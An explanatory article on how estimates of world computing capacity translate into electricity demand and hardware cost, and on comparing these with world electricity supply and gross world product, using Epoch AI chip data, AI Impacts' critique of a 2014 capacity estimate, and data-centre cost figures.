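# Physical and Economic Limits of Computing Capacity Relative to GDP and Energy Supply

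## What is computing capacity, and how is it tied to energy and money?

Computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's computers could perform each second if they all ran at full speed. Computers cost money to build and use electricity to run, so any estimate or projection of computing capacity implies a hardware cost and a demand for electricity. Analysts can compare the cost with the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, and the demand with the electricity it generates. Researchers have used such comparisons to reject estimates of how much hardware exists, and forecasters have used them to warn that computing cannot keep growing at its past rate.

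The arithmetic is short, but the definitions need some care because most errors come from dividing one quantity by another of a different kind, such as the value of all existing computers by one year's income.

### Capacity and computation

Computing capacity is the combined speed of all installed computers. A computer's speed is the number of floating-point operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s (FLOPS in older texts). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Although the unit contains "per second", capacity is a stock, because it describes the equipment in place on a given date, whether or not it is in use. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which the research group has since marked as out of date, put the world total at the end of 2015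 at between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Annual computation is the number of operations that machines carry out over a year. It is a flow:

annual computation = capacity × utilisation × seconds in a year

Utilisation is the fraction of peak capacity in actual use. In rough notes that AI Impacts quotes, the researcher Vipul Naik guessed that the world's computers were doing 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOP/s (one zetta is 10²¹) and could do 10 to 1,000 at full capacity, which implies a utilisation of about 1%. His capacity figures were probably far too high, but low utilisation is believable because most laptops and office machines sit idle for most of the day. Owners of expensive AI chips have good reason to keep them busier. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a capacity of 10²¹ FLOP/s yields about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 1% utilisation and about 1.6 × 10²⁸ at 50%.

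Analysts often measure AI hardware capacity by counting chips. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts other chips to H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. By this measure, the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

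The "8-bit" in that definition means that eight binary digits represent each number. Chips calculate faster with fewer digits, usually in inverse proportion to the number of digits, so the same chip has about twice the FLOP/s at 8 bits as at 16. A capacity given in FLOP/s without the number of bits is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more. The peak speed is also a theoretical specification, and Epoch AI cautions that actual performance can differ from it.

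### Power, electricity and total energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, and one TWh is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. Companies tend to announce data centres in gigawatts, while national statistics mostly use terawatt-hours. Converting between the two requires an assumption about average load. For example, a one-gigawatt site with an average load of 60% uses about 5.3 TWh a year.

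The world used about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is an average of about 3,300 GW. The agency forecasts that annual use will reach 30,700 TWh in 2027.

Electricity is only part of the energy people use. Cars also burn petrol, and household boilers burn gas. Total energy supply includes these fuels too, and is usually measured in exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules). Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports an IEA total of 655 EJ for 2025. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports an Energy Institute total of just over 600 EJ. The totals probably differ because the two organisations have different rules about what to count, but the gap is small compared with the factors of ten that separate many projections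 of computing.

In the same units, world electricity use is about 103 EJ, roughly a sixth of the IEA's total, so computing's share of electricity is about six times its share of energy. A hypothetical computing sector using 1,000 TWh a year would take 3.5% of the world's electricity but only 0.55% of its energy. The energy share overstates the room for growth, because computers run on electricity and power stations lose much of the energy in their fuel. Carbon Brief puts the loss in burning fossil fuels at roughly two-thirds. Electricity demand also grew faster than total energy demand in 2025, by about 3% compared with 1.3%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

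### GDP, sales and wealth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value added in a country in a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis defines value added as an industry's gross output, which is mainly its sales, minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it uses up in production. Suppose a chipmaker sells a processor for $25,000 to a firm that builds it into a server and sells the server for $35,000. Sales total $60,000, but that counts the processor twice. If we ignore the chipmaker's own purchases, the chipmaker adds $25,000 of value and the server firm adds $10,000, for a total of $35,000, which is the price of the server.

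Double counting is large across a whole economy. The explanatory page *What is Gross Output?* gives BEA estimates for the third quarter of 2021 of $41.8 trillion for US gross output and $23.2 trillion for GDP, a ratio of 1.8. A staff analysis by the Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014) in the US Congress also described gross output as nearly double GDP. So dividing the combined revenues of chipmakers, server builders and cloud companies by GDP does not strictly give a share of GDP. Capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, is a safer numerator because national accounts count the final purchase of a new machine once, as investment.

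The sum of all countries' GDP is gross world product (GWP). The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from the April *World Economic Outlook*, puts it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, with national currencies converted at market exchange rates. The IMF's 2025 total is $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. Market exchange rates are better for comparing GWP with hardware spending because chips trade internationally at dollar prices. Using the purchasing power parity total instead would cut hardware spending's share of GWP by 44%.

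The dollar totals also include inflation and currency movements. They rise by almost 7% between 2025 and 2026, while the IMF expects real output, at market exchange rates, to grow by 2.6%. A projection of hardware spending in constant dollars should therefore be compared with GWP in constant dollars.

Wealth is a stock, the value of everything people own at a given moment, including land, houses and machines. The world's installed computers are part of that wealth. Their total value can exceed a year's GDP, just as a family can own a house worth several times its annual income.

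A footnote on the AI Impacts page shows how easily a stock can be confused with a yearly flow. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's computers could perform 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007. Hardware then cost about half a cent for each million instructions per second, so the whole stock was worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's GWP of $66 trillion. This is good enough to check that the capacity estimate was not absurd. But a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the share of world output spent on computers in 2007, which was smaller because people had bought the machines over several years.

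The share of the stock bought in a single year depends on how long machines last and how fast the stock is growing. AI Impacts assumes elsewhere on the page that hardware lasts about three years. If purchases were equal each year, one year's buying would be a third of the stock, about $330 billion or 0.5% of GWP. But purchases were not equal, since capacity nearly doubled every year between 2000 and 2007 on Hilbert and López's figures. If purchases double every year, the latest year accounts for four-sevenths of a three-year stock, or about $570 billion (0.9% of GWP) at 2007 prices. Treating the whole stock as one year's purchases therefore overstates annual spending by a factor of between 1.75 and 3, and by more if machines last longer.

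### Three identities

Three equations connect computing with energy and money. They hold by definition for any technology, so disagreements concern the numbers that go into them. The first is

energy = computation ÷ energy efficiency

where energy efficiency is the number of operations that a machine performs per joule. If a set of machines performs 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 10¹² FLOP per joule, it uses 10¹⁵ joules, or 0.28 TWh. Dividing both sides by time gives the same relation for power: operations per second divided by operations per joule gives watts.

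The efficiency figure must cover the whole installation, but published figures often cover only the chip. Epoch AI calculates chip power from thermal design power, which is roughly the most power a chip can draw for a sustained period. It adds that an AI data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networks and the building. The overhead multiplier is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its AI chips. A better-known ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE), divides the site's total power by the power of all its computing equipment, so it is lower for the same site.

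For money the corresponding equation is

hardware cost = capacity ÷ price-performance

where price-performance is the capacity that one dollar of hardware buys. The numerator here is capacity, since an idle chip costs as much to buy as a busy one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. That is 40 H100e per million dollars, and at this rate a million H100e cost $25 billion. The sum covers chips only. In a small set of public listings that Epoch AI collected, complete H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per chip, and the data centre itself is a further expense. The result is also the value of a stock. Over the lifespan of three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely, $25 billion of chips works out at between $4 billion and $8 billion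 a year, which is a figure that one can properly set beside annual GWP.

Projections need a version for change over time:

growth factor of energy = growth factor of computation ÷ growth factor of efficiency

If computation grows tenfold while machines become five times as efficient, energy use doubles. The growth factor for energy use is the growth factor for computation divided by the growth factor for efficiency. If computation doubles every year and efficiency improves by 25% a year, energy use grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, or 60% a year. Subtracting the percentages would wrongly give 75%. Over ten years, computation grows about 1,000-fold, efficiency about 9-fold and energy use about 110-fold. If efficiency improved by 40% a year instead, energy use would grow only about 35-fold. Growth in hardware cost is calculated the same way, by dividing the growth factor for capacity by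 the growth factor for price-performance.

### Why compare with world totals?

Computers cannot use more electricity in a year than the world generates that year, and annual investment in computers cannot exceed gross world product (GWP). A projection that breaks either limit must be wrong, even if nobody can yet say which of its assumptions has failed. World totals also grow slowly. The IEA expects electricity demand to rise by 3.8% in 2027. If a use of electricity began at 1% of the total and grew by 60% a year while supply grew by 3.8%, it would need all the world's electricity in under eleven years.

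| Quantity | Total for the year | Average rate | One percent of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use, 2025 | 28,600 TWh (103 EJ) | 3,300 GW | 286 TWh, or 33 GW |
| Total energy supply, 2025 (IEA count) | 655 EJ | 20,800 GW | 6.6 EJ, or 208 GW |
| GWP, 2025, market exchange rates | $118.2 trillion | – | $1.18 trillion |
| GWP, 2026, projected | $126.3 trillion | – | $1.26 trillion |

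A projection of computing's electricity use can become doubtful long before it reaches 100% of world supply. Suppose computing grew from a negligible share of world electricity to 20% while other users' consumption stayed the same. Generation would have to rise by a quarter, or about 7,150 TWh. World demand grew by around 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. At that pace, computing would need all the growth for about nine years, leaving none for factories, vehicles or air conditioning. This is possible, but anyone who projects it should explain who would build the power stations or which other users would give up their supply.

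Naik's capacity estimate has both difficulties. AI Impacts took the cheapest hardware it knew of in 2015, at $3 for a billion FLOP/s, and spread the price over three years of use. At that price, maintaining Naik's estimated capacity would have cost between $10 trillion and $1,000 trillion a year, or 13% to 1,300% of a GWP of about $80 trillion. The upper end is impossible. AI Impacts rejected the lower end as implausible because its own reading of market data suggested that the world had spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015.

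The conclusion depends on the price of hardware as well as the capacity. If hardware became ten times cheaper and GWP stayed the same, the lower end of Naik's range would cost 1.3% of GWP, and the objection would be much weaker.

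## How is a quantity of computation converted into electricity?

Dividing the number of operations in a job by the hardware's energy efficiency, in operations per joule, gives the electricity used. This method requires an assumption about utilisation. Nobody counts the operations that all the world's AI chips perform in a year, so estimates of the world total start from the number of chips sold and the power each can draw. These estimates require an assumption about average load, meaning average power as a share of the maximum.

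### Starting from operations

Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier language model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and it needs about 2,000 W, including its share of servers, networks and cooling. Its peak efficiency is therefore about 10¹² FLOP per joule. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed while drawing full power, the training run uses 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 70 gigawatt-hours (0.07 TWh).

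At 20% utilisation and the same power, the run would use 140 gigawatt-hours. Real chips draw somewhat less power when they do less computation, but a chip waiting for data from memory can still draw much of its maximum power. A machine's utilisation and average load can therefore be quite different.

Using 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit also doubles the energy at 40% utilisation. Nvidia's data sheets normally give chip speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves these speeds because most tasks cannot use the mode. Without this correction, the energy estimate for the same training run would fall by half, to 35 gigawatt-hours.

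### From chips sold to rated power

For the world total, Epoch AI has a table of AI chip sales by type and quarter, with the rated power of each type. Rated power here is thermal design power. The third quarter of 2025 is the latest for which the January 2026 version of the table is complete:

| Chip | Units sold | Rated power per chip (W) | Total (MW) | Capacity (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
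| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 1,400 | 757 | 1,367 |
| Nvidia B200 | 347,000 | 1,200 | 416 | 877 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | 500 | 288 | 388 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 380 | 277 | 677 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 700 | 105 | 115 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 127,000 | 700 | 89 | 127 |
| Other types | 233,000 | – | 184 | 342 |
| All | 2.7 million | – | 2,116 | about 3,890 |

The chips sold in that quarter average 544 W per H100e, compared with 700 W for an H100. The Ascend 910C needs about 910 W per H100e and the TPU v6e about 410 W, so one country or company may need twice as much power as another with the same capacity.

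The quarters since the start of 2022 add up to 11.8 GW, in line with the figure of over 10 GW that Epoch AI announced in January. The sum leaves out most of the last quarter's Nvidia and Google sales and all of AMD's. It also includes about a million older Amazon chips for which the table has no power figure. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which raises the total, but it expects the effect to be small because most of the chips are new. More than half of the 11.8 GW dates from 2025.

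The unit counts are estimates too. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from AI computing among chip types, then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. This gives 4.3 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 2.54 million Blackwell chips (the next generation) by October 2025, excluding versions made for China. Nvidia's chief executive had announced 4 million and 3 million. Using Nvidia's figures would raise the world total, including overhead, by only about 1 GW. The estimates for Amazon are weaker because they rest on indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports. For a typical chip and quarter, the uncertainty is about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

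### Power for everything except the chips

For sites using Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips, Epoch AI builds up the overhead multiplier from three ratios:

overhead multiplier = 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The factor of 1.53 covers other parts inside the server, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips. The factor of 1.14 adds computing equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches. The factor of 1.4 adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. A B200 with a rated power of 1,200 W accounts for about 1,840 W at the server, 2,090 W across all the computing equipment and 2,930 W at the site's connection to its power supply. The chip itself accounts for 41% of the total.

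For the world total, Epoch AI rounds the multiplier to 2.5 and estimates about 30 GW for all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, which is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

The multiplier depends on the server and on how efficiently the site is cooled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,275 W per chip for a standard H100 server, or 1.82 times the chip's 700 W, rather than 1.53 times. With the same allowances for networks and cooling, an H100 needs about 2,030 W, so the multiplier is 2.9. Google and Amazon cool their buildings more efficiently, so Epoch AI assumes a final ratio of 1.2 for them, and the multiplier with Blackwell servers is 2.1. Applying 2.1 or 2.9 to all 11.8 GW would put the world total at 25 GW or 34 GW. The choice of overhead therefore changes the total by a factor of up to 1.4, while assumptions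 about precision or utilisation can change it by more.

The 1.4 figure is PUE at peak load, and cooling uses the most power on hot days. Operators usually report an annual average, which tends to be lower. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. The peak ratio is right for sizing a grid connection, but it overstates annual energy use.

### How many of the chips were running?

The chips would need 30 gigawatts if they were all installed and running at full load. At the end of 2025, many were still in warehouses, in transit or on half-built server racks. Manufacturers record a sale when they deliver the chips, and the buyer may be a server assembler that has not yet sent them on to a data centre.

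There is little direct evidence on the delay between a chip's sale and its use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that time to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) approximates the running stock from earlier sales. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the running stock at that date equalled everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million.

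These numbers understate the running chips' share of the 30 GW, because the chips still waiting were the newest and so the most efficient. In the sales table, chips sold by the end of June had a total rated power of 8.8 GW, and those sold by the end of September had 10.9 GW. With the 2.5 multiplier, these totals become about 22 GW and 27 GW at full load.

Assuming that every chip takes equally long to go into service biases estimates when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which a third of chips go into service at once and the others wait a year. The chips that go into service at once would come disproportionately from the latest and largest deliveries, so an estimate that applied a one-year delay to every chip would be too low. Delays also change over time. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks held up many installations for months after the servers had arrived.

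### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

At full load all year, 30 GW amounts to 263 TWh. Estimates of AI data centres' actual consumption in 2025, such as the IEA's for AI-focused sites, should be much lower.

The largest correction is for growth within the year. The 30 GW figure is for the stock on 31 December, and a chip switched on in November used electricity for at most two months of 2025. If chips enter service one quarter after they are sold, the sales table implies that those in service averaged about 7.2 GW of rated power over the year, or 18 GW with overhead, which is 157 TWh at full load. If the lag is two quarters, the average with overhead is about 14 GW, or 123 TWh. Lag and growth together therefore reduce the original 263 TWh by 40% to 53%, before any allowance for chips that were installed but idle.

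Average load is harder to estimate. Epoch AI notes that a chip's power draw varies with the work it is doing. If average load were between 60% and 80%, consumption in 2025 would have been roughly 75 to 125 TWh. Replacing the peak ratio for cooling and losses with an annual average would lower this further, by 14% if the average were 1.2 instead of 1.4.

Differences in definition could move the comparison either way. A chip count covers AI chips wherever they are, including those in ordinary data centres, and leaves out all other computers. A category such as "AI-focused data centres" covers buildings, so it misses AI chips housed elsewhere and includes any other machines on the site. A two- or threefold gap between 263 TWh and an estimate of consumption therefore doesn't mean that either is wrong. The larger number is useful for estimating how much generating capacity the chips could need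 at once, and the smaller one for calculating their share of a year's electricity.

### How fast is the total growing?

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the computing capacity that manufacturers sold each quarter and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The total stock of computing capacity would grow at the same rate only if these additions had been growing steadily for some time, and they had not. A later Epoch AI update found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 2.5-fold rate seems the better starting point for projections.

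Power grows more slowly than capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the stock in the sales table rose from 6.9 million to 18 million H100e, or 2.6-fold, even with the last quarter incomplete. Rated power rose from 5.4 GW to 11.8 GW, or 2.2-fold. The average efficiency of the stock therefore improved by about 20%. This is less than the improvement in the newest chips because older ones stay in service.

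The 30 GW estimate is now nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the stock of 20 million H100e grew by that factor during 2026, it would reach about 52 million. Chips sold in late 2025 required 1.36 kW per H100e, including overhead. At that rate, the additional 32 million would need about 43 GW, bringing the total to more than 70 GW. More efficient new chips would lower that total. Ostrovsky describes the power needs of AI data centres as roughly doubling each year, which would give 60 GW.

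Peak arithmetic speed may also be the wrong measure for some of this growth, because running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI included both when it measured the capacity to run agents, and found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year. For this kind of work, electricity per unit of useful output must have fallen much faster than electricity per H100e.

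### From gigawatts back to computing capacity

Companies often disclose their power capacity but not their chips, so analysts also estimate computing capacity from power. OpenAI, for example, reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The calculation divides power by watts per chip and multiplies by the capacity of each chip, so the result depends on which chips OpenAI was using. Epoch AI reads the 1.9 GW as the power of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. On that basis, one megawatt supports about 340 H100e of A100s (the generation before the H100), 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of B200s in GB200 racks. OpenAI would have 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all B200s.

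OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. It rented mostly Nvidia chips, reportedly on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. A longer delay between sale and operation would mean fewer Blackwell chips in the 2025 additions. In the central case, the fleet has about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips, which gives 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million H100e for 1,900 MW. Older A100s and smaller adjustments bring the median to 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The best reason to trust the method is that a separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million.

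If OpenAI meant the power of whole sites, less power would have gone to the computing equipment, and the estimate would fall by up to about 30%, to around 1.2 million. Epoch AI gives this interpretation a 10% chance.

The same method gives fewer H100e per megawatt for Anthropic. In a leaked memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 GW, and Epoch AI thinks roughly half of this went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt. The result is 1.19 million H100e, or 865 per megawatt. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

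Comparing power figures from different sources can mislead when they include different overheads. OpenAI's 1.9 GW excludes cooling and covers chips in service, while the world's 30 GW includes cooling and covers every chip sold. Dividing one by the other therefore understates OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing, at about 6%. With a multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and losses, OpenAI's sites needed about 2.7 GW, or 10% to 12% of the 22 to 27 GW that the world's running chips could draw. Measured by computing capacity, OpenAI's share was 11% to 15% (1.74 million of 12 to 16 million H100e).

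## How is computation converted into money, and what does a comparison with world output reveal?

To turn computing capacity into a yearly cost, multiply it by the price of hardware and divide by the number of years the hardware lasts:

annual cost = capacity × price per unit of capacity ÷ lifetime

The result is the cost of keeping the stock constant. AI Impacts used this calculation to reject Naik's estimate of the world's computing capacity. The upper part of Naik's range was impossible. The case against the lower end is weaker because it depends on a hardware price that may have been ten times too high.

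### The inventory and the extrapolation

Naik started from Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's information technology. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012) describes the inventory, which covered 60 kinds of technology between 1986 and 2007 and drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computation. Hilbert and López measured computers in instructions per second. An instruction is one basic command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

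| Year | World total (instructions per second) | Average growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | 63% a year |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 87% a year |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10²⁰ | 95% a year |

The total combines general-purpose computers, which include PCs, servers, games consoles, phones and pocket calculators, with application-specific computers. The latter are chips that do one job inside another device, such as the microcontroller in a microwave oven or the graphics processing unit (GPU) that draws images on a screen. Between 1986 and 2007, general-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%, so the general-purpose share fell from 41% to 3%. GPUs had been the largest part of the total since the mid-1990s.

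The inventory is therefore least complete for application-specific chips, which make up most of the total. Hilbert and López considered their count of general-purpose computers complete, but they sampled only three kinds of application-specific chip. Their first article, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), gave a headline figure of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007 for general-purpose computers alone, about a thirtieth of the later total. The semiconductor industry's forecast of computing's energy use also drew on this inventory.

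Naik compiled his notes in early 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He guessed that the world's computers could perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If both groups had kept growing at their earlier rates for seven years, the total would have reached about 1.5 × 10²², near the bottom of his range. The top of the range is almost 70 times that total, so past growth alone does not support an estimate that high.

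Naik warned that running every computer at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy. He estimated that computing uses roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity a year and that computers perform a hundredth of the computation they could. If electricity use rose in proportion to computation, full use would take 100,000 TWh a year, or 3.5 times the electricity the world used in 2025. The true increase would be smaller because idle machines draw power too. This objection applies only to running the machines. Somebody would still have had to buy them all, even if most sat idle, so a comparison with money can test the capacity figure directly.

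### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts priced Naik's range at $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s), or $1 per GFLOP/s for each year of use, and got a yearly cost of 13% to 1,300% of gross world product (GWP).

Grace (2016), writing for the same group, compared the value of the world's computing hardware with global wealth, which was about $250 trillion. She tripled Naik's figures to allow for two more years of growth and multiplied them by $3 per GFLOP/s. At that price, the hardware would have been worth between $100 trillion and $10,000 trillion, or 40% to 4,000% of global wealth.

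Grace then looked for an explanation other than a mistaken capacity estimate. Large computing projects might have been unusually cheap, but the price data already included supercomputers, and the American supercomputer Titan did not seem to be cheaper per operation than the GPUs inside it. The wealth figure might have been wrong, but comparing with GDP instead gave roughly the same anomaly. The capacity estimate was the remaining explanation, though neither check tested whether $3 was too high for hardware in general.

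AI Impacts replaced Naik's figure with one based on spending, but the market data were poor. One report put worldwide hardware revenue at $193 billion in 2009, while the data company Statista reported spending of $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. AI Impacts could not explain the jump and settled on a range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion for 2015.

At $3 per GFLOP/s, that money would buy 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by three, to include purchases from the two previous years, gives 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹. AI Impacts thought the true figure was probably lower, by up to a factor of four, because spending had been rising and many buyers had not chosen the cheapest hardware. That lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹. But this was below Hilbert and López's figure for 2007, and the world's capacity had presumably not shrunk since then, so AI Impacts raised the bottom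 to 2 × 10²⁰.

The final range, 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, would cost between 0.3% and 1.9% of GWP a year. These percentages are believable, but neither is independent evidence that the new capacity estimate is right. The upper one is circular, because AI Impacts estimated capacity by dividing $1,500 billion a year by the price of computing, then multiplied by the same price to get back $1,500 billion, or 1.9% of $80 trillion. The lower one comes from valuing the 2007 inventory at 2015 prices.

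The new range also implied that capacity had grown by a factor of only 1 to 7.5 in about nine years, or at most 25% a year, after two decades of growth at 61% and 86%. AI Impacts suggested that hardware prices might have been falling more slowly or that spending might have dropped, and called for more research into the slowdown.

Another possible explanation is that the slow growth follows largely from the group's own price assumption. Its check on the 2007 inventory used half a cent per million instructions per second, or $5 per billion. If an instruction is roughly equal to a FLOP, as AI Impacts assumed, hardware became only 40% cheaper between 2007 and 2015, an improvement in price-performance of less than 7% a year. With prices falling that slowly, capacity could have kept growing at its old rate only if spending had soared. If the assumed price is wrong, there may be no puzzle.

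### How reliable is the check?

AI Impacts now warns at the top of the page that its contents may have been inaccurate even in 2015, and refers readers to a later analysis of GPUs and TPUs. It does not say which input may be wrong, but the price of $3 per GFLOP/s is a good candidate. According to a reader's comment below the page, Microsoft's 2017 Xbox console runs at 6 trillion FLOP/s. The console sold for $499 at launch, or about 8 cents per GFLOP/s. That is about 1/36 of the $3 price, and two years of ordinary price decline could explain only a small part of the difference.

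Number format could explain much of the rest. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* gives the speed of an H100 as 26 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 756 trillion in a less precise mode meant for AI. The second figure assumes sparsity, without which the speed is half as high. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a price of $30,000 for the chip, so one GFLOP/s costs $1.15 at 64 bits but 4 to 8 cents in the AI mode. AI Impacts did not specify a number format for its $3 price, so that price and Naik's capacity figure may refer to different kinds of operation.

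Suppose the right price in 2015 was 30 cents. Naik's lower end would have cost 1.3% of GWP, well within the range AI Impacts believed the world was spending. The estimate based on spending would have risen tenfold, to between 3 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, and growth since 2007 would have been 35% to 62% a year. The top of Naik's range would still have cost 130% of GWP. The check can therefore rule out 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but not 10²², even if the price is wrong by a factor of ten.

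Using the cheapest price is a cautious way to test Naik's estimate, because buyers paid more on average and the true cost would have been even higher. But when AI Impacts converted spending into capacity, the cheapest price gave a maximum. Hardware spending also covers screens, cases and storage, which add no FLOP/s.

A longer computer lifetime would not make Naik's estimate plausible. If computers lasted six years instead of three, the formula would halve the cost of Naik's lower end to 6.5% of GWP. But the formula applies to a constant stock, and Naik's estimate relied on rapid growth. If capacity grew by 86% a year, the latest year's purchases would make up 46% of the stock even if nobody ever discarded a computer. At $3 per GFLOP/s, those purchases would cost about $14 trillion, or 17% of GWP.

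Idle machines cannot explain the problem either, since their owners have paid for them. Naik quotes an estimate from Hilbert and López that personal computers use 6% to 9% of their capacity, and one from the futurist Ray Kurzweil of 0.1% to 1% for home computers. Applying the hardware price only to the operations that computers actually perform would be a mistake. For the lower end of Naik's range, it would give 0.13% of GWP and hide the problem.

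The assumption that one instruction equals one FLOP is harder to assess. Some instructions do no arithmetic, while others process several numbers at once. Naik's notes mark the conversion as an open question. The conversion matters most for GPUs, which do many operations in parallel and made up most of the 2007 total.

Later counts suggest that world capacity reached Naik's range some years after 2014. In the comment, the same reader assumed 4 billion personal devices in 2021, each with a few trillion FLOP/s, but wrote this speed as 3 × 10⁹ instead of 3 × 10¹². The corrected total is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is probably too high because many of the devices are phones or old laptops. The evidence for AI chips is much better. Epoch AI counts 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which amount to about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. At $25,000 each, they would cost $500 billion. AI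 Impacts had priced half as much capacity at $10 trillion a year.

### The cost of one gigawatt

For AI data centres, analysts now usually give the price per gigawatt of power instead of per FLOP/s. This avoids the problem of number formats, and it includes the building and its electrical equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The detailed budget is for a 200-megawatt site, so each item below is five times the published one:

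- computing equipment: $28 billion (68%)
- buildings, cooling and internal electrical systems: $11 billion (27%)
- substations, grid connections and other power infrastructure: $2 billion (5%)

The gigawatt here is the power of the whole site. With a PUE of 1.2, about 833 MW reaches the computing equipment, enough for about 5,850 of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the site has about 421,000 chips and costs about $97,000 per chip. This is several times the price of an H100, partly because the chips are newer and partly because the figure includes the rest of the site.

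An earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh, from March 2026, reached the same total by a different method. It priced computing equipment at $40 million per megawatt and assumed that this equipment used 70% of the site's capacity. The September draft counts racks instead. The match is somewhat reassuring, but the two estimates may not be independent, because an economist revising a paper has reason to recheck any method that changes the main result.

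Other estimates differ more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, compared with Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure reflected future, more expensive chips. Bernstein attributed 39% of its own estimate to GPUs, 13% to networking, and almost a third to mechanical and electrical systems.

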